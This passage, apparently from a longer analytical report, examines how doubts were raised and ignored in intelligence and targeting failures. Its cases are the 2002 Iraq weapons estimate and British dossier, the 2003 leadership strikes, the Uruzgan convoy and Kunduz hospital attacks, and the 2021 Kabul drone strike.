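A conclusion that depends on three inferences, each about 70 percent likely, has about a one in three chance of being right, unless other evidence supports it. Readers of the estimate saw only the last inference, so they could not calculate these odds. The WMD Commission also found that satellites had begun to photograph suspect sites more often, so some of the apparent rise in activity may have been due to the larger number of pictures.

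### Curveball

The claim that Iraq made biological agents in mobile laboratories came almost entirely from one Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed his reports to the DIA, which circulated them under the code name Curveball. US agencies had no direct access to him. They relied largely on his word when they wrote that every key part of Iraq's biological weapons programme was active and that most parts were larger than before 1991.

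He admitted to the Guardian in 2011 that he had made it up. According to the WMD Commission, the Defense Department officials who handled his reports never vetted him, and CIA analysts gave his stories too much weight because they matched what the analysts already believed. The commission also noted that a series of items on one subject in the President's daily intelligence brief felt like confirmation, even when every item came from the same source.

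The DIA had already declared a second informant a fabricator, but his claims still appeared in the estimate and then in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Agencies had no uniform rule requiring them to recall a report once they knew its source had lied. By the time of the speech, some intelligence officials also had serious doubts about Curveball, but nobody told Powell while he was removing weak claims from his text.

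### The aluminium tubes, and where the dissents appeared

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy. The CIA judged that they were for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be bodies for 81-millimetre rockets. Iraq had declared rockets to inspectors in 1996 whose tubes had the same dimensions and alloy. But the Army's experts on conventional weapons thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets and probably not meant for them, and the CIA took this opinion as support for its own.

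The agencies' positions in the estimate did not line up neatly:

| Agency | Tubes meant for centrifuges? | Nuclear programme restarting? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA, joined by the agencies for intercepts and imagery | Yes | Yes, chiefly because of the tubes |
| Department of Energy | No, rockets | Yes, because of other evidence |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | No, rockets | No |

The Department of Energy's other evidence included reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. None of the other agencies relied on these reports much, and they later turned out to be based on forged documents. The majority therefore agreed on the conclusion while one member rejected the main reason for it, which a count of conclusions does not show. Similarly, two agencies vetting a target could both vote to concur that a building is a barracks for reasons that contradict each other.

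All these dissents were in print. The key judgements at the front of the classified estimate included the Department of Energy's view of the tubes and the State Department bureau's wider doubts. According to the WMD Commission, the President's summary included the bureau's view that the evidence showed "at most" a limited effort. The bureau's full argument about the tubes was in an annex, as was its opinion that the African uranium story was "highly dubious", which appeared about 60 pages after the passage on uranium. In an unclassified paper released to the public on 4 October, the CIA wrote that most specialists thought the tubes were for nuclear use and that some disagreed, but did not mention that the dissenters included the government's own nuclear experts. Congress authorised the war a week later. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read past the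 summary of the classified estimate.

This is a harder case than Khartoum, where superiors discouraged analysts from writing down their doubts. In 2002 the doubters had the right expertise, objected in time and were correct about the tubes. But no procedure required the majority to answer a dissent or look for evidence that would settle it. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that no one used the formal tools for challenging assumptions, such as red teams (people assigned to argue against a judgement) and devil's advocates. The CIA did ask contractors to analyse the tubes, but the contractors received information only from the CIA, did not question the other agencies and finished in one day.

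New evidence arrived before the invasion, after UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. They visited a vaccine institute that the estimate had named as a weapons site and found no sign of weapons work. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency investigated the tubes and found that what they saw was consistent with Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets. US analysts concluded that Iraq was fooling inexperienced inspectors. The inspections put people with no stake in the original judgement at the site, which the reviewers in the Belgrade case had lacked, but the findings did not change the analysts' judgement.

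### The British dossier

Butler's committee printed successive British texts side by side, showing how the doubts disappeared. In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes assessments for ministers, reported "very little intelligence" on Iraq's chemical programme and judged that Iraq might have hidden small quantities of weapons. On 24 September the government told the public in a dossier that Iraq had "a useable chemical and biological weapons capability". Careless editing was not the only cause of the change, since new intelligence had arrived in the meantime, but some of that intelligence later proved unreliable.

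Butler's committee found that "warnings were lost" when officials turned assessments into the dossier, according to passages reproduced in Fox News' *Raw Data*. It also found that the dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the intelligence but not beyond, and that publishing it in the Joint Intelligence Committee's name was a mistake. Because readers trusted that name, using it put more weight on the intelligence "than it could bear", as The Independent quoted the finding.

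Brian Jones, who led the chemical and biological weapons experts at the Defence Intelligence Staff, had objected in writing to the dossier's wording. His managers replied that a further report settled the matter, but it was too secret for him to see, so he could not assess it. The Secret Intelligence Service withdrew the report in July 2003, and the Butler Review concluded that the experts should have seen it. State Department analysts had also faced the question of whether unseen evidence supported the case against al-Shifa, but they established that the CIA had nothing more.

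### The question of political pressure

All three inquiries cleared politicians of dictating the intelligence. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that pressure had caused the exaggerations. The analysts the WMD Commission interviewed all denied that pressure had changed their judgements. In Britain, the Butler review found "no evidence of deliberate distortion", according to the Arms Control Association. Tony Blair told Parliament that "no one lied, no one made up intelligence", the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported.

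Critics replied that the American inquiries had asked too narrow a question. The Senate committee postponed examining whether officials' public statements had matched the intelligence, and the White House refused to show it the President's daily briefs. The commission saw the relevant briefs but was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence", according to a line quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. The commission wanted leaders to push the agencies harder, but Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that nobody could judge that advice without knowing whether too much pushing by the White House had caused the failure. Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the jump from earlier assessments to the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.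 Former US intelligence officials told Salon (2004) that Butler's conclusions were shallow and clubbish.

Asking analysts whether they gave in to pressure is a weak test, because few would admit it and those influenced by the mood of their office may not realize it. The CIA's ombudsman told the Senate committee that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than anything he had seen in 32 years, though he was speaking mainly of alleged links to terrorism. Still, the presumption that Iraq had weapons probably did not depend on White House pressure. The CIA reached its view of the tubes in 2001, when no invasion was imminent, Curveball's reports began in 2000, and foreign services shared the presumption. Pressure may better explain why so few people wanted to reopen the question in the autumn of 2002.

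In 2008 the Senate committee's majority finished the postponed work. It found that officials' statements about the weapons had mostly reflected the intelligence but had left out the disagreements within it, and that claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda had gone beyond the intelligence.

### Fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders

American forces opened the invasion on 20 March 2003 by bombing al-Dura farm in Baghdad, after a CIA informant wrongly reported that Saddam Hussein was there. The attack caused 15 civilian casualties. Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War* counts 50 air strikes on Iraqi leaders during the campaign, none of which killed its intended target. The four strikes that Human Rights Watch researchers studied killed 42 civilians.

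Many of these attacks relied on Thuraya satellite phones, which work out their own position from GPS signals. American intelligence intercepted the position and used it as the target. According to the manufacturer, the position was accurate only to within 100 metres. A bomb that destroyed everything within 20 metres would cover 4 per cent of that area, so a guided bomb could hit its coordinates exactly and still miss the caller. As in Belgrade, a rough location was used as a precise aimpoint. The position also could not show who was holding the phone. In early April, Central Command ordered its own troops to stop using Thuraya phones because they had become a security risk, and Iraqi leaders may well have recognised the risk sooner.

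According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*, the Pentagon answered that other sources backed up the phone data. Human Rights Watch believes these sources were mostly human informants, and their record was poor. Edward Atkeson, a retired American general, told RFE/RL that the strikes were legitimate in concept, but that an area of that size in a city might hold 500 people.

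Human Rights Watch praised the preparation of fixed targets, for which staff had estimated civilian harm months ahead. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to personally approve any strike likely to cause more than 30 civilian casualties. Speed took priority in the leadership strikes, and a Defense Department source said that staff had not made adequate estimates of civilian harm for all of them.

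The results should have prompted a rethink. Even if each strike had only a one in five chance of success, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1 in 87, and the chance of 50 in a row would be about 1 in 70,000. The method's success rate was therefore almost certainly below one in five, and a running tally would have shown this well before the fiftieth strike. But a tally needs good damage assessment, and a senior Central Command official called that process "broken" because it could not keep up with the fighting. After a strike in Basra on 5 April, officials announced the death of Ali Hassan al-Majid, the general known as Chemical Ali, but US forces captured him alive in August.

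### Rules for better analysis

Congress responded to the Iraq failure and the attacks of 11 September 2001 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created a Director of National Intelligence over all the intelligence agencies. Section 1017 required the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out alternative analysis, also called red-team analysis, "as appropriate". This wording lets the organisation whose judgement is in question decide whether the analysis is needed, and the aluminium tubes case showed that an organisation that feels certain sees no need for it.

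The director turned other parts of the law into Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. Its nine tradecraft standards require analysts, among other things, to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumption, consider alternatives and say whether a judgement has changed. The 2015 version also gives probability terms numerical ranges, such as 55 to 80 per cent for "likely" and 80 to 95 per cent for "very likely". An analyst who followed these rules could not have written that Iraq "has" chemical weapons on the evidence of 2002, but one who sincerely believed it could still have written "almost certainly".

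Marcoci and colleagues (2019) asked 15 raters to score 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems against criteria taken from the directive. Individual raters' scores agreed poorly, even after training, but scores averaged across a group were reliable. The researchers therefore advised using at least three raters for each report. A single supervisor with a checklist is thus unlikely to apply the standards consistently.

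### Israel's devil's advocates

Israel had long had a permanent unit for challenging intelligence assessments. Egypt and Syria surprised the country in October 1973 because its military intelligence was convinced that Egypt would not attack without better aircraft and missiles. Afterwards the intelligence directorate set up this small review unit, often known by an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "on the contrary". According to a 2007 Brookings Institution paper by Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, the unit's officers are experienced and known for unconventional thinking. They criticise the research division's papers and write their own, arguing for possibilities that others dismiss. Their memos go straight to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers.

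The unit therefore has separate interests and direct access to top leaders. However, it works largely from the same intercepts and reports as everyone else and cannot make anyone act. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli media reported that the unit's head had warned senior officials several times in the preceding weeks, disputing the prevailing view that fear of Israel was deterring Hamas from a major confrontation. The warnings are not known to have predicted the date or scale of the attack. Officials may also have learned to discount the unit's papers, since a unit assigned to disagree will do so whether or not there is a threat.

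A more specific warning came from outside the unit. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israel had obtained Hamas's plan for the attack more than a year before it happened. In July 2023 a veteran analyst in the army's signals intelligence unit saw that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised her work but called the scenario "totally imaginative". The analyst believed her argument and had evidence for it, but she had no more success than the people whose job was to raise doubts.

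### What the experiments found

Analysis of competing hypotheses is the technique that intelligence agencies have recommended most for countering confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised the technique. An analyst lists the possible explanations along the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, marks where each item conflicts with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the fewest conflicts. In principle, this makes it harder to collect support for a preferred explanation.

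Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses on 50 British intelligence analysts. Some used the technique, which they had just learned, and the others worked as they liked. All of them judged, from given statistics, the probability that a person belonged to each of four tribes, so the right answers were known. Analysts using the technique were better at telling which information was useful, but the others were slightly more accurate. Two simple calculations cut the mean error by 61 per cent. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged them across analysts.

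Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied written accounts of analysts' reasoning, apparently from the same exercise. The trained analysts skipped some of the steps. The evidence that the technique reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and the technique may have made judgements less consistent. In an experiment published in 2019, Martha Whitesmith of King's College London found that it did not protect people from confirmation bias or from giving evidence too much weight because of when it appeared. A small study by Lehner and colleagues (2008) found a benefit, but only among participants who had no experience as analysts.

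These small studies tested brief training on artificial problems, and months of practice might produce better results. Still, they put the burden of proof on those who recommend the technique. More training also would not change the fact that the technique takes the evidence in the grid as given. An analyst filling in a grid in 2002 could have entered Curveball's reports in several rows and counted them as separate items.

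Research on dissent bears directly on the Israeli unit. In work published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared a person who sincerely held a minority view with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group did not know the first kind's own opinion, knew that the second agreed with the argument they were assigned, and knew that the third disagreed with it. Sincere dissent prompted more and better ideas than any of the three. A companion study suggested that a devil's advocate can lead people to think of more arguments for their original position, perhaps because they feel they have heard the other side.

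Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found a smaller gap in an experiment with 201 employees and managers. Groups whose members all agreed at the start mostly asked for information that supported their choice. Real disagreement countered this well, while an assigned advocate helped only somewhat. An advocate is therefore better than nothing, and a manager who has to appoint one should pick someone who already has doubts. None of these experiments measured whether dissent stops a bad decision by senior people who face deadlines and are running a war. The State Department's bureau in 2002 and the Israeli analyst in 2023 dissented sincerely, but neither prevailed.

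### Whether the standards cover targets

Directive 203 covers the analytic products of the intelligence agencies, including the DIA and the agency that analyses imagery. It does not mention target folders or database entries. A DIA paper arguing that a building is a barracks therefore has to meet the standards, but the category code assigned to the building as a result apparently does not. A later Pentagon instruction extends the standards to all-source analysts across the military, so they probably apply to an analyst at Central Command when she writes an assessment. When she fills in a target folder, she works under the rules of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

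Those rules, as far as they are public, contain no equivalent duty to consider alternatives. For the hypothetical barracks beside the naval base, two sentences at the top of the folder would meet such a duty: "Likely a barracks (55 to 80 per cent), based on a two-year-old image. If the navy has given up the building, it may now be in civilian use."

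## Afghanistan 2010 and 2015: why doubts did not stop attacks

Rules for wording written judgements don't help much when crews identify a target from video and what they hear over the radio. American forces in Afghanistan attacked many such dynamic targets, usually to protect troops on the ground. Two of these attacks went badly wrong and are unusually well documented, because the aircraft recorded their crews' conversations and the military later released transcripts. In both, someone raised a doubt that proved correct while there was still time to act on it.

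### The convoy in Uruzgan

Early on 21 February 2010, three vehicles carrying Afghan civilians drove down a mountain in Uruzgan province. A US Special Forces team and Afghan troops were fighting militants near the village of Khod, and commanders suspected that the convoy was bringing reinforcements. According to *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011), a Predator drone crew in Nevada, video screeners in Florida, the crew of an AC-130 gunship overhead and the team on the ground followed the convoy for more than four hours. The captain leading the ground team had to decide whether to attack without being able to see the vehicles.

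The screeners were analysts who searched the drone's video for weapons, women and children. They typed what they saw into a chat channel, and the drone crew passed it on to the captain by radio. The people whose job was to look most carefully therefore had no direct contact with the captain, who made the decision.

At 5.34 a.m. the pilot and the camera operator thought they saw a man with a rifle, and the screeners reported "a possible weapon". The crew had been calling the people "individuals" and "guys". According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, they now began calling them "MAMs" (military-age males). Minutes later the screeners reported at least one child. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot asked why the screener had not said "possible" child, and why the screeners were so quick to report children but not a rifle.

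At 7.38 the pilot told the ground team that the screeners saw 21 military-age males, no females and "two possible children". The team asked whether he meant teenagers or toddlers. In the exchange printed in Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011), the camera operator answered "Not toddlers" and the pilot suggested early teens. The ground team's radio operator said that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous, so two possible children whom nobody could see clearly were now considered possible fighters.

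The convoy then turned away from the Americans. The captain took this as a sign that the enemy was manoeuvring and that someone important was on board, according to an account reposted in Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015), and he ordered the attack. Earlier information had described a possible weapon and possible children. The helicopter crews, who had arrived late, heard instead that there was positive identification of at least three weapons and 21 military-age males, and nobody mentioned adolescents.

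After the first salvo the helicopter crews saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women were present, and stopped firing. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. The exact number of dead remains uncertain. Elders from the victims' villages said two boys, aged three and four, were among the dead.

Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the attack, put much of the blame on the Predator crew. He wrote that they had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He also criticised the command posts that should have analysed the crew's reports for the captain. Those posts then waited about 12 hours to report that civilians had probably died.

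Several people could have halted the attack. The captain could have asked for a closer look, and the command posts had hours to question the crew's account. The screeners had no stake in the attack, but they could not speak to the captain or delay him. The helicopter crews did stop, after only a glimpse of coloured cloth. This suggests that fairly modest evidence can stop an attack if it reaches someone who is about to fire and is free to hold back.

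Afterwards the Army's special operations command suggested that some of the screeners might avoid definite calls for fear of liability because they were civilian contractors. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that McHale rejected this because he found nothing the screeners did or failed to do that had harmed the operation. The screeners had reported the children, and the uniformed crew had resisted the report.

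### A hospital on the no-strike list

The captain in Uruzgan had no file that could identify the people in the vehicles, but in Kunduz the database already correctly identified the building that was hit. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) documents this. The Taliban captured the northern city on 28 September 2015. Two days later, US Special Forces and Afghan units fought their way back in and occupied the police chief's compound. They expected to stay for 24 hours but were still there on 3 October. A trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) stood just over 900 metres away.

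The hospital had been on the no-strike list since October 2014. When the fighting began, MSF sent its coordinates to the military again, and by 3 October at least 35 people had received them by email. None of this information reached the crew of the AC-130 gunship sent to support the troops on the evening of 2 October. The aircraft took off 69 minutes early because the troops were under attack, and the crew left without their usual briefing or a chart of protected sites. An officer emailed them a chart that showed the hospital, but the aircraft's data link failed before they received it. Nobody checked that it had arrived or tried to radio the information to them.

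That night Afghan special forces planned to raid a compound that they said the Taliban held. It belonged to the National Directorate of Security, the Afghan intelligence service. The American ground commander wanted the gunship to support the raid. Neither he nor his air controller, the soldier who directs aircraft to targets, could see the compound. They relied on coordinates and descriptions from the Afghans, some of them relayed through an interpreter, and did not tell the aircrew this.

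### What the crew asked, and who answered

The coordinates were correct, but the gunship had moved away from the city to avoid a threat from the ground, and at that distance its television camera pointed at an open field. The camera operator searched nearby and found a large walled compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. The navigator asked whether this was the target. After checking with the ground commander, who checked with the Afghans, the controller said yes. When the navigator later reported nine men there, the controller replied within a minute that the Taliban held the compound and so all nine were hostile.

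The gunship then moved overhead, where its sensors were more accurate, and the camera operator tried the coordinates again. This time they led him straight to the real target, a different compound that he thought looked like a prison. He told the crew that before they started declaring people hostile, he wanted to be "100% sure that this is the correct compound". The navigator said "Copy" and the pilot did not respond.

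The controller said he had great confidence in his coordinates. The navigator replied that they had led to an open field. That was true only of the first attempt, and he never mentioned the second. He asked for a description, and the controller said the compound had an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. Much of this would fit many Afghan compounds. The hospital's north gate had a covered overhang, and after some discussion the crew decided it could count as an arch. One of them later wrote that they then knew "with 100% certainty" that they had the right place.

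The crew sensibly looked for more evidence, but what they found made them more certain that the wrong building was the target. They trusted a second-hand description over coordinates that had just led them somewhere else, perhaps because seeing the field earlier had made good coordinates look unreliable.

Most of the crew's later questions were about how to attack. When the controller asked them to "soften the target", they asked what he meant, and he told them to destroy anything that might impede the Afghan force. The camera operator complained that the controller was being very vague. The navigator asked which rules of engagement applied and was told self-defence. But the crew had seen no hostile act, and they could see that the Afghan convoy was about nine kilometres from its objective and not under fire. The navigator also asked the controller to confirm that the target was the T-shaped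 building, and the controller, who had never seen the building, said "Affirm".

None of these answers came from anyone who could see the building. The crew could have exposed the mistake by giving someone with the no-strike list the coordinates of the compound they were watching. They finally sent those coordinates to headquarters at 2.07 a.m., but nobody acknowledged the message, and the crew opened fire a minute later.

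The gunship crew fired 211 rounds in 30 minutes. At 2.19 a Doctors Without Borders representative telephoned the special operations headquarters to say that the hospital was under attack. Staff there thought the gunship was firing at armed people north of the hospital, so they asked the crew to confirm that the hospital, "to the south", was unharmed. The crew did not know that the T-shaped building they were firing at was the hospital, and replied that all their fire had hit that building or its compound. The order to stop came at 2.38. The investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. Doctors Without Borders (2016) put the final toll at 42 dead, including 14 of its staff.

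### The findings and MSF's objections

The investigators concluded that nobody on the aircraft or in the ground force knew the building was a hospital. But they found that the ground commander had wilfully broken the rules of engagement and that his account of a convoy pinned down by gunfire was implausible. They also found that he and the aircraft commander had failed to distinguish civilians from combatants, and that the crew had not taken feasible precautions. Sixteen people faced disciplinary measures, according to JURIST's *US report* (2016), but none faced criminal charges. According to Texas Public Radio (2016), the Pentagon said the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

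MSF rejected this standard. Its president, Meinie Nicolai, said that the military had in effect admitted to an uncontrolled operation in a crowded city, and that she could not understand why nobody had called off the attack. MSF argued that an attack can be a grave breach of the laws of war even if nobody meant to hit a hospital, and that the penalties were too light given the deaths. It wanted an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body created under Additional Protocol I, but the American and Afghan governments never gave the required consent.

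The law on intent is less settled than either side suggested. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for some unlawful attacks on civilians, while other courts and treaties require more. MSF had a strong case for an outside inquiry because General John Campbell commanded the forces under investigation, appointed the investigating officer, and decided which findings to approve. He rejected several general findings because they did not concern the immediate cause of the strike. However, the investigating officer came from another command, and his report was harsh.

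The investigators also suggested that a red cross or red crescent on the roof might have prevented the attack. MSF had put two of its own flags there. But the investigators added that the building was brightly lit even though military aircraft were known to be overhead, which should have made the crew question whether the Taliban were using it as a headquarters.

### The pressures against challenge

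Central Command partly blamed "fatigue and high operational tempo", according to its summary, quoted by Gawker. The Special Forces in Kunduz had fought for almost four days with little rest. But the gunship crew had recently refuelled and watched the compound for 68 minutes, and the investigators did not consider the target time-sensitive. The drone crew in Uruzgan had hours. In Kunduz the rush did more harm earlier in the evening, when it left the crew without their briefing and their chart. It also left little time to consider whether an aircrew who had flown one combat mission together should work with a controller who had never directed aircraft in combat.

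The evidence that rank silenced doubts is weaker, because neither transcript shows a senior officer ordering a subordinate to keep quiet. People deferred to each other's roles instead. In Kunduz, the fire control officer began to raise a concern about the order by telling the navigator, "I don't want to tell you how to do your job but". Only the navigator was talking to the controller, so he had to pass on any doubt for it to reach the controller. The camera operator in Kunduz and the screeners in Uruzgan depended on someone else to repeat what they had said, and that person could drop it without deciding to overrule them.

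Fear of missing a threat was probably stronger. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) explains that Special Forces worked in small, lightly armed groups that often needed air support quickly. If they wrongly dismissed a convoy as harmless, their own men might die within the hour. The ground commander in Kunduz had seen most attacks come from the west, where both compounds stood, and the investigators thought his general fear of that side was reasonable. Fear also affects what people see. In an NPR interview carried by Yellowstone Public Radio (2022), Azmat Khan of the New York Times said the crew behind the 2021 Kabul strike had mistaken a laptop bag for a threat, a kind of error she had found repeatedly.

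Secrecy played a smaller part in Afghanistan than in Khartoum, where the White House had deliberately involved few people, but separate chains of command had a similar effect. At the time of the Uruzgan attack, Special Forces reported separately from the rest of the coalition, and General Stanley McChrystal brought most of them under his direct control a few weeks later, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*. In Kunduz, the special operations headquarters did not know which compound the Afghans planned to raid, so it had a drone watching a prison in another part of the city. MSF's hospital staff could only telephone a headquarters that did not know what the gunship was aiming at.

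Senior reviewers mostly saw summaries. A general approved the operation to retake Kunduz on the basis of slides in which risk was mentioned once and rated medium. Lawyers had reviewed the plan, but nobody had consulted the no-strike list, although it was available. After the attack, an officer in the air component went through the recording with a legal adviser and concluded that the crew had followed procedure. He told his superior that there had been about ten minutes of dialogue about "target confirmation", a summary that would sound reassuring to anyone who had not read the dialogue.

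Crews may have attacked because nobody rewards a cancelled strike, but there is no direct evidence of this. The argument rests on what the military chooses to record. After Kunduz, Campbell approved a recommendation to review every strike on a building so that others could learn from it. Such a review would not cover a crew that held fire because something looked wrong. In 2010 NATO commanders had considered honouring troops for "courageous restraint", but the idea was poorly received and no medal was created. However, officers do lose promotions over bad strikes, which gives them some reason for caution.

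### Judging a process by its known failures

Investigators examined these conversations because the attacks hit the wrong targets. Every mistaken strike got through whatever checks it met, so a list of such strikes can't show how often the checks work. Ignored doubts are also easy to find afterwards. Crews who hit the right target probably voice many doubts too, but nobody transcribes those conversations.

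An invented example shows what is missing. Out of 1,000 attacks, 20 hit the wrong target, and someone voiced a doubt before 16 of those. Someone also voiced a doubt before 84 of the 980 correct attacks. The chances of error are then

with a doubt: 16 / 100 = 16%

without a doubt: 4 / 900 = 0.4%

Of the 100 doubts, 84 were unfounded. Someone who studied only the 20 failures would miss this. They would find an ignored doubt in four out of five and might conclude that a doubt nearly proves a mistake. Pausing after each doubt would still make sense if a pause does little harm, because an error is about 36 times as likely when there is a doubt as when there is none. But this calculation requires the number of unfounded doubts and the number of attacks that doubts have already stopped. The US military does not appear to publish either figure.

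The available data cover only narrower questions, such as how often misidentification leads to civilian harm. *Mistakes in War* (2024) separates misidentification, where forces attack the wrong person or building, from failure to notice civilians near a genuine target. Larry Lewis, who once led the Pentagon's work on preventing civilian casualties, has attributed roughly half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. The New York Times obtained the military's own assessments of harm in Iraq and Syria, which listed misidentification as a factor in only about 4 per cent of cases. At the sites the newspaper's reporters visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

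These studies cover different wars and count different things, so the gap between a third and a half means little. The gap between 4 and 17 per cent is more significant. The New York Times found that the military had dismissed many allegations after very little checking. An assessor who watches the same video as the crew and accepts their label for the people in it will tend to miss a misidentification for the same reason the crew did. The official share is therefore probably too low.

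Lewis also tested whether long observation protects civilians. According to Common Dreams (2013), he used military data from mid-2010 to mid-2011 to compare drones, which can circle for hours, with crewed aircraft. A passage quoted by Duck of Minerva (2014) says drone attacks were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties. The two kinds of aircraft may have had different missions, so the drones themselves may not be the cause. But the result fits what happened in Uruzgan, where hours of watching gave the crew more time to build a case for attacking.

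Compared with the total number of strikes, the civilian deaths that the military acknowledged look few, but a survey of strike sites found that strikes killed civilians far more often than the coalition acknowledged. PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS* reported 31,406 strikes in Iraq and Syria and 1,139 acknowledged civilian deaths, or about one death for every 28 strikes. If the military's count is right, the great majority of strikes killed no civilians. Khan and Anand Gopal surveyed strike sites in northern Iraq for the New York Times Magazine in 2017 and found that about one strike in five had killed civilians, some 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged at the time.

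Changes in the rules offer a rough test of whether restraint works. International forces caused 39 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan in 2008 and 9 per cent in 2012, after major American reforms, according to USIP, though their share could also have fallen because the other side killed more people. In 2017 the United States relaxed its rules for air strikes. *Afghanistan's Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes, 2017-2020* (Crawford, 2020) found that the number of civilians killed by US-led air strikes rose by 330 per cent between 2016 and 2019. American aircraft also dropped far more bombs in those years, so the figures can't show how much of the rise came from worse decisions about each target.

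## The Kabul strike of 2021 and the checks built and cut after it

On 26 August 2021, while American troops were flying people out of Kabul, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at an airport gate. Three days later an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, killing ten civilians. One was the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid group. CIVIC (2021), which campaigns for civilians in war, lists the others as a cousin, three of Ahmadi's children and five younger children, one of them aged two.

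The people watching the car in Kabul seem to have become more certain the longer they watched. This differs from Uruzgan and Kunduz, where the attacks went ahead even though someone had raised a correct doubt.

### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, described the events hour by hour at a briefing that U.S. Central Command (2021) later published. In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders at the airport and the strike cell (the team that tracks a target and prepares the attack) received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some of which conflicted. ISIS-K's plan to use a white Corolla came up repeatedly. Other intelligence pointed to a compound where ISIS-K planners were thought to be working, and up to six drones watched it on the morning of 29 August. Ahmadi's car pulled up there at 8.52.

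| Time | What the drones showed | How the strike cell read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.52 | A man at the compound hands over a bag | Like the bag used in the airport bombing | A laptop bag from Ahmadi's boss |
| 9.35 | The car stops at a second compound | Part of a suspicious route | The aid group's office |
| 2.00 to 3.47 | Men load the boot | Explosives | Containers of water |
| 4.51 | The car backs into a courtyard and a man approaches | A co-conspirator | The Ahmadi family's home |

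The innocent explanations come partly from Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, which notes that Ahmadi's home had an unreliable water supply. By bad luck, the strike cell received intelligence at about 11.20 that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies somewhere in Kabul, while three men were unloading bags and jugs at the office.

How much an act should count against someone depends on how much more often a guilty person would do it than an innocent one. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was at first a 5 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 19) that this was the bombers' car, and that the strike cell then saw five suspicious acts. If each act were twice as likely from bombers as from anyone else, the odds would become

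1/19 × 2⁵ = 32/19, or a 63 per cent chance

If each were only 1.1 times as likely, because people in Kabul carry bags and water all day, the result would be

1/19 × 1.1⁵ = 1.6/19, or an 8 per cent chance

The video is the same in both cases. To tell which figure is more accurate, someone would have to follow a few ordinary cars for comparison, but McKenzie said the drones had followed nobody else as closely.

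McKenzie insisted this was "not a rushed strike", but also said his forces had lacked time to study the target's pattern of life, or normal routine. Both can be true, since eight hours is long enough to follow a car but not to learn what it does on other days. Still, the Corolla spent more than three and a half of those hours at the aid group's office. A list of aid groups' addresses would have been separate evidence, but there is no public record that anyone consulted one.

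The attack came at 4.53, when the car had stopped. The strike cell believed that no civilians were nearby and set the missile to explode inside the vehicle. The video had shown a child two minutes before the attack, though Lieutenant General Sami Said, who later reviewed the strike, called the child "100% not obvious", according to Stars and Stripes (2021). That September, three people told CNN that the CIA had warned of civilians in the area, possibly including children, but only seconds before the missile hit.

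### The first official account

At a briefing on 30 August, broadcast by CNN (2021), Major General Hank Taylor said that the military had struck "a vehicle known to be an imminent ISIS-K threat" and that significant secondary explosions had followed. Two days later General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike righteous. The secondary explosions seemed to prove that the car had held a bomb. Analysts later concluded that a propane tank behind the car most likely caused the fireball, although they could not rule out a small amount of explosive.

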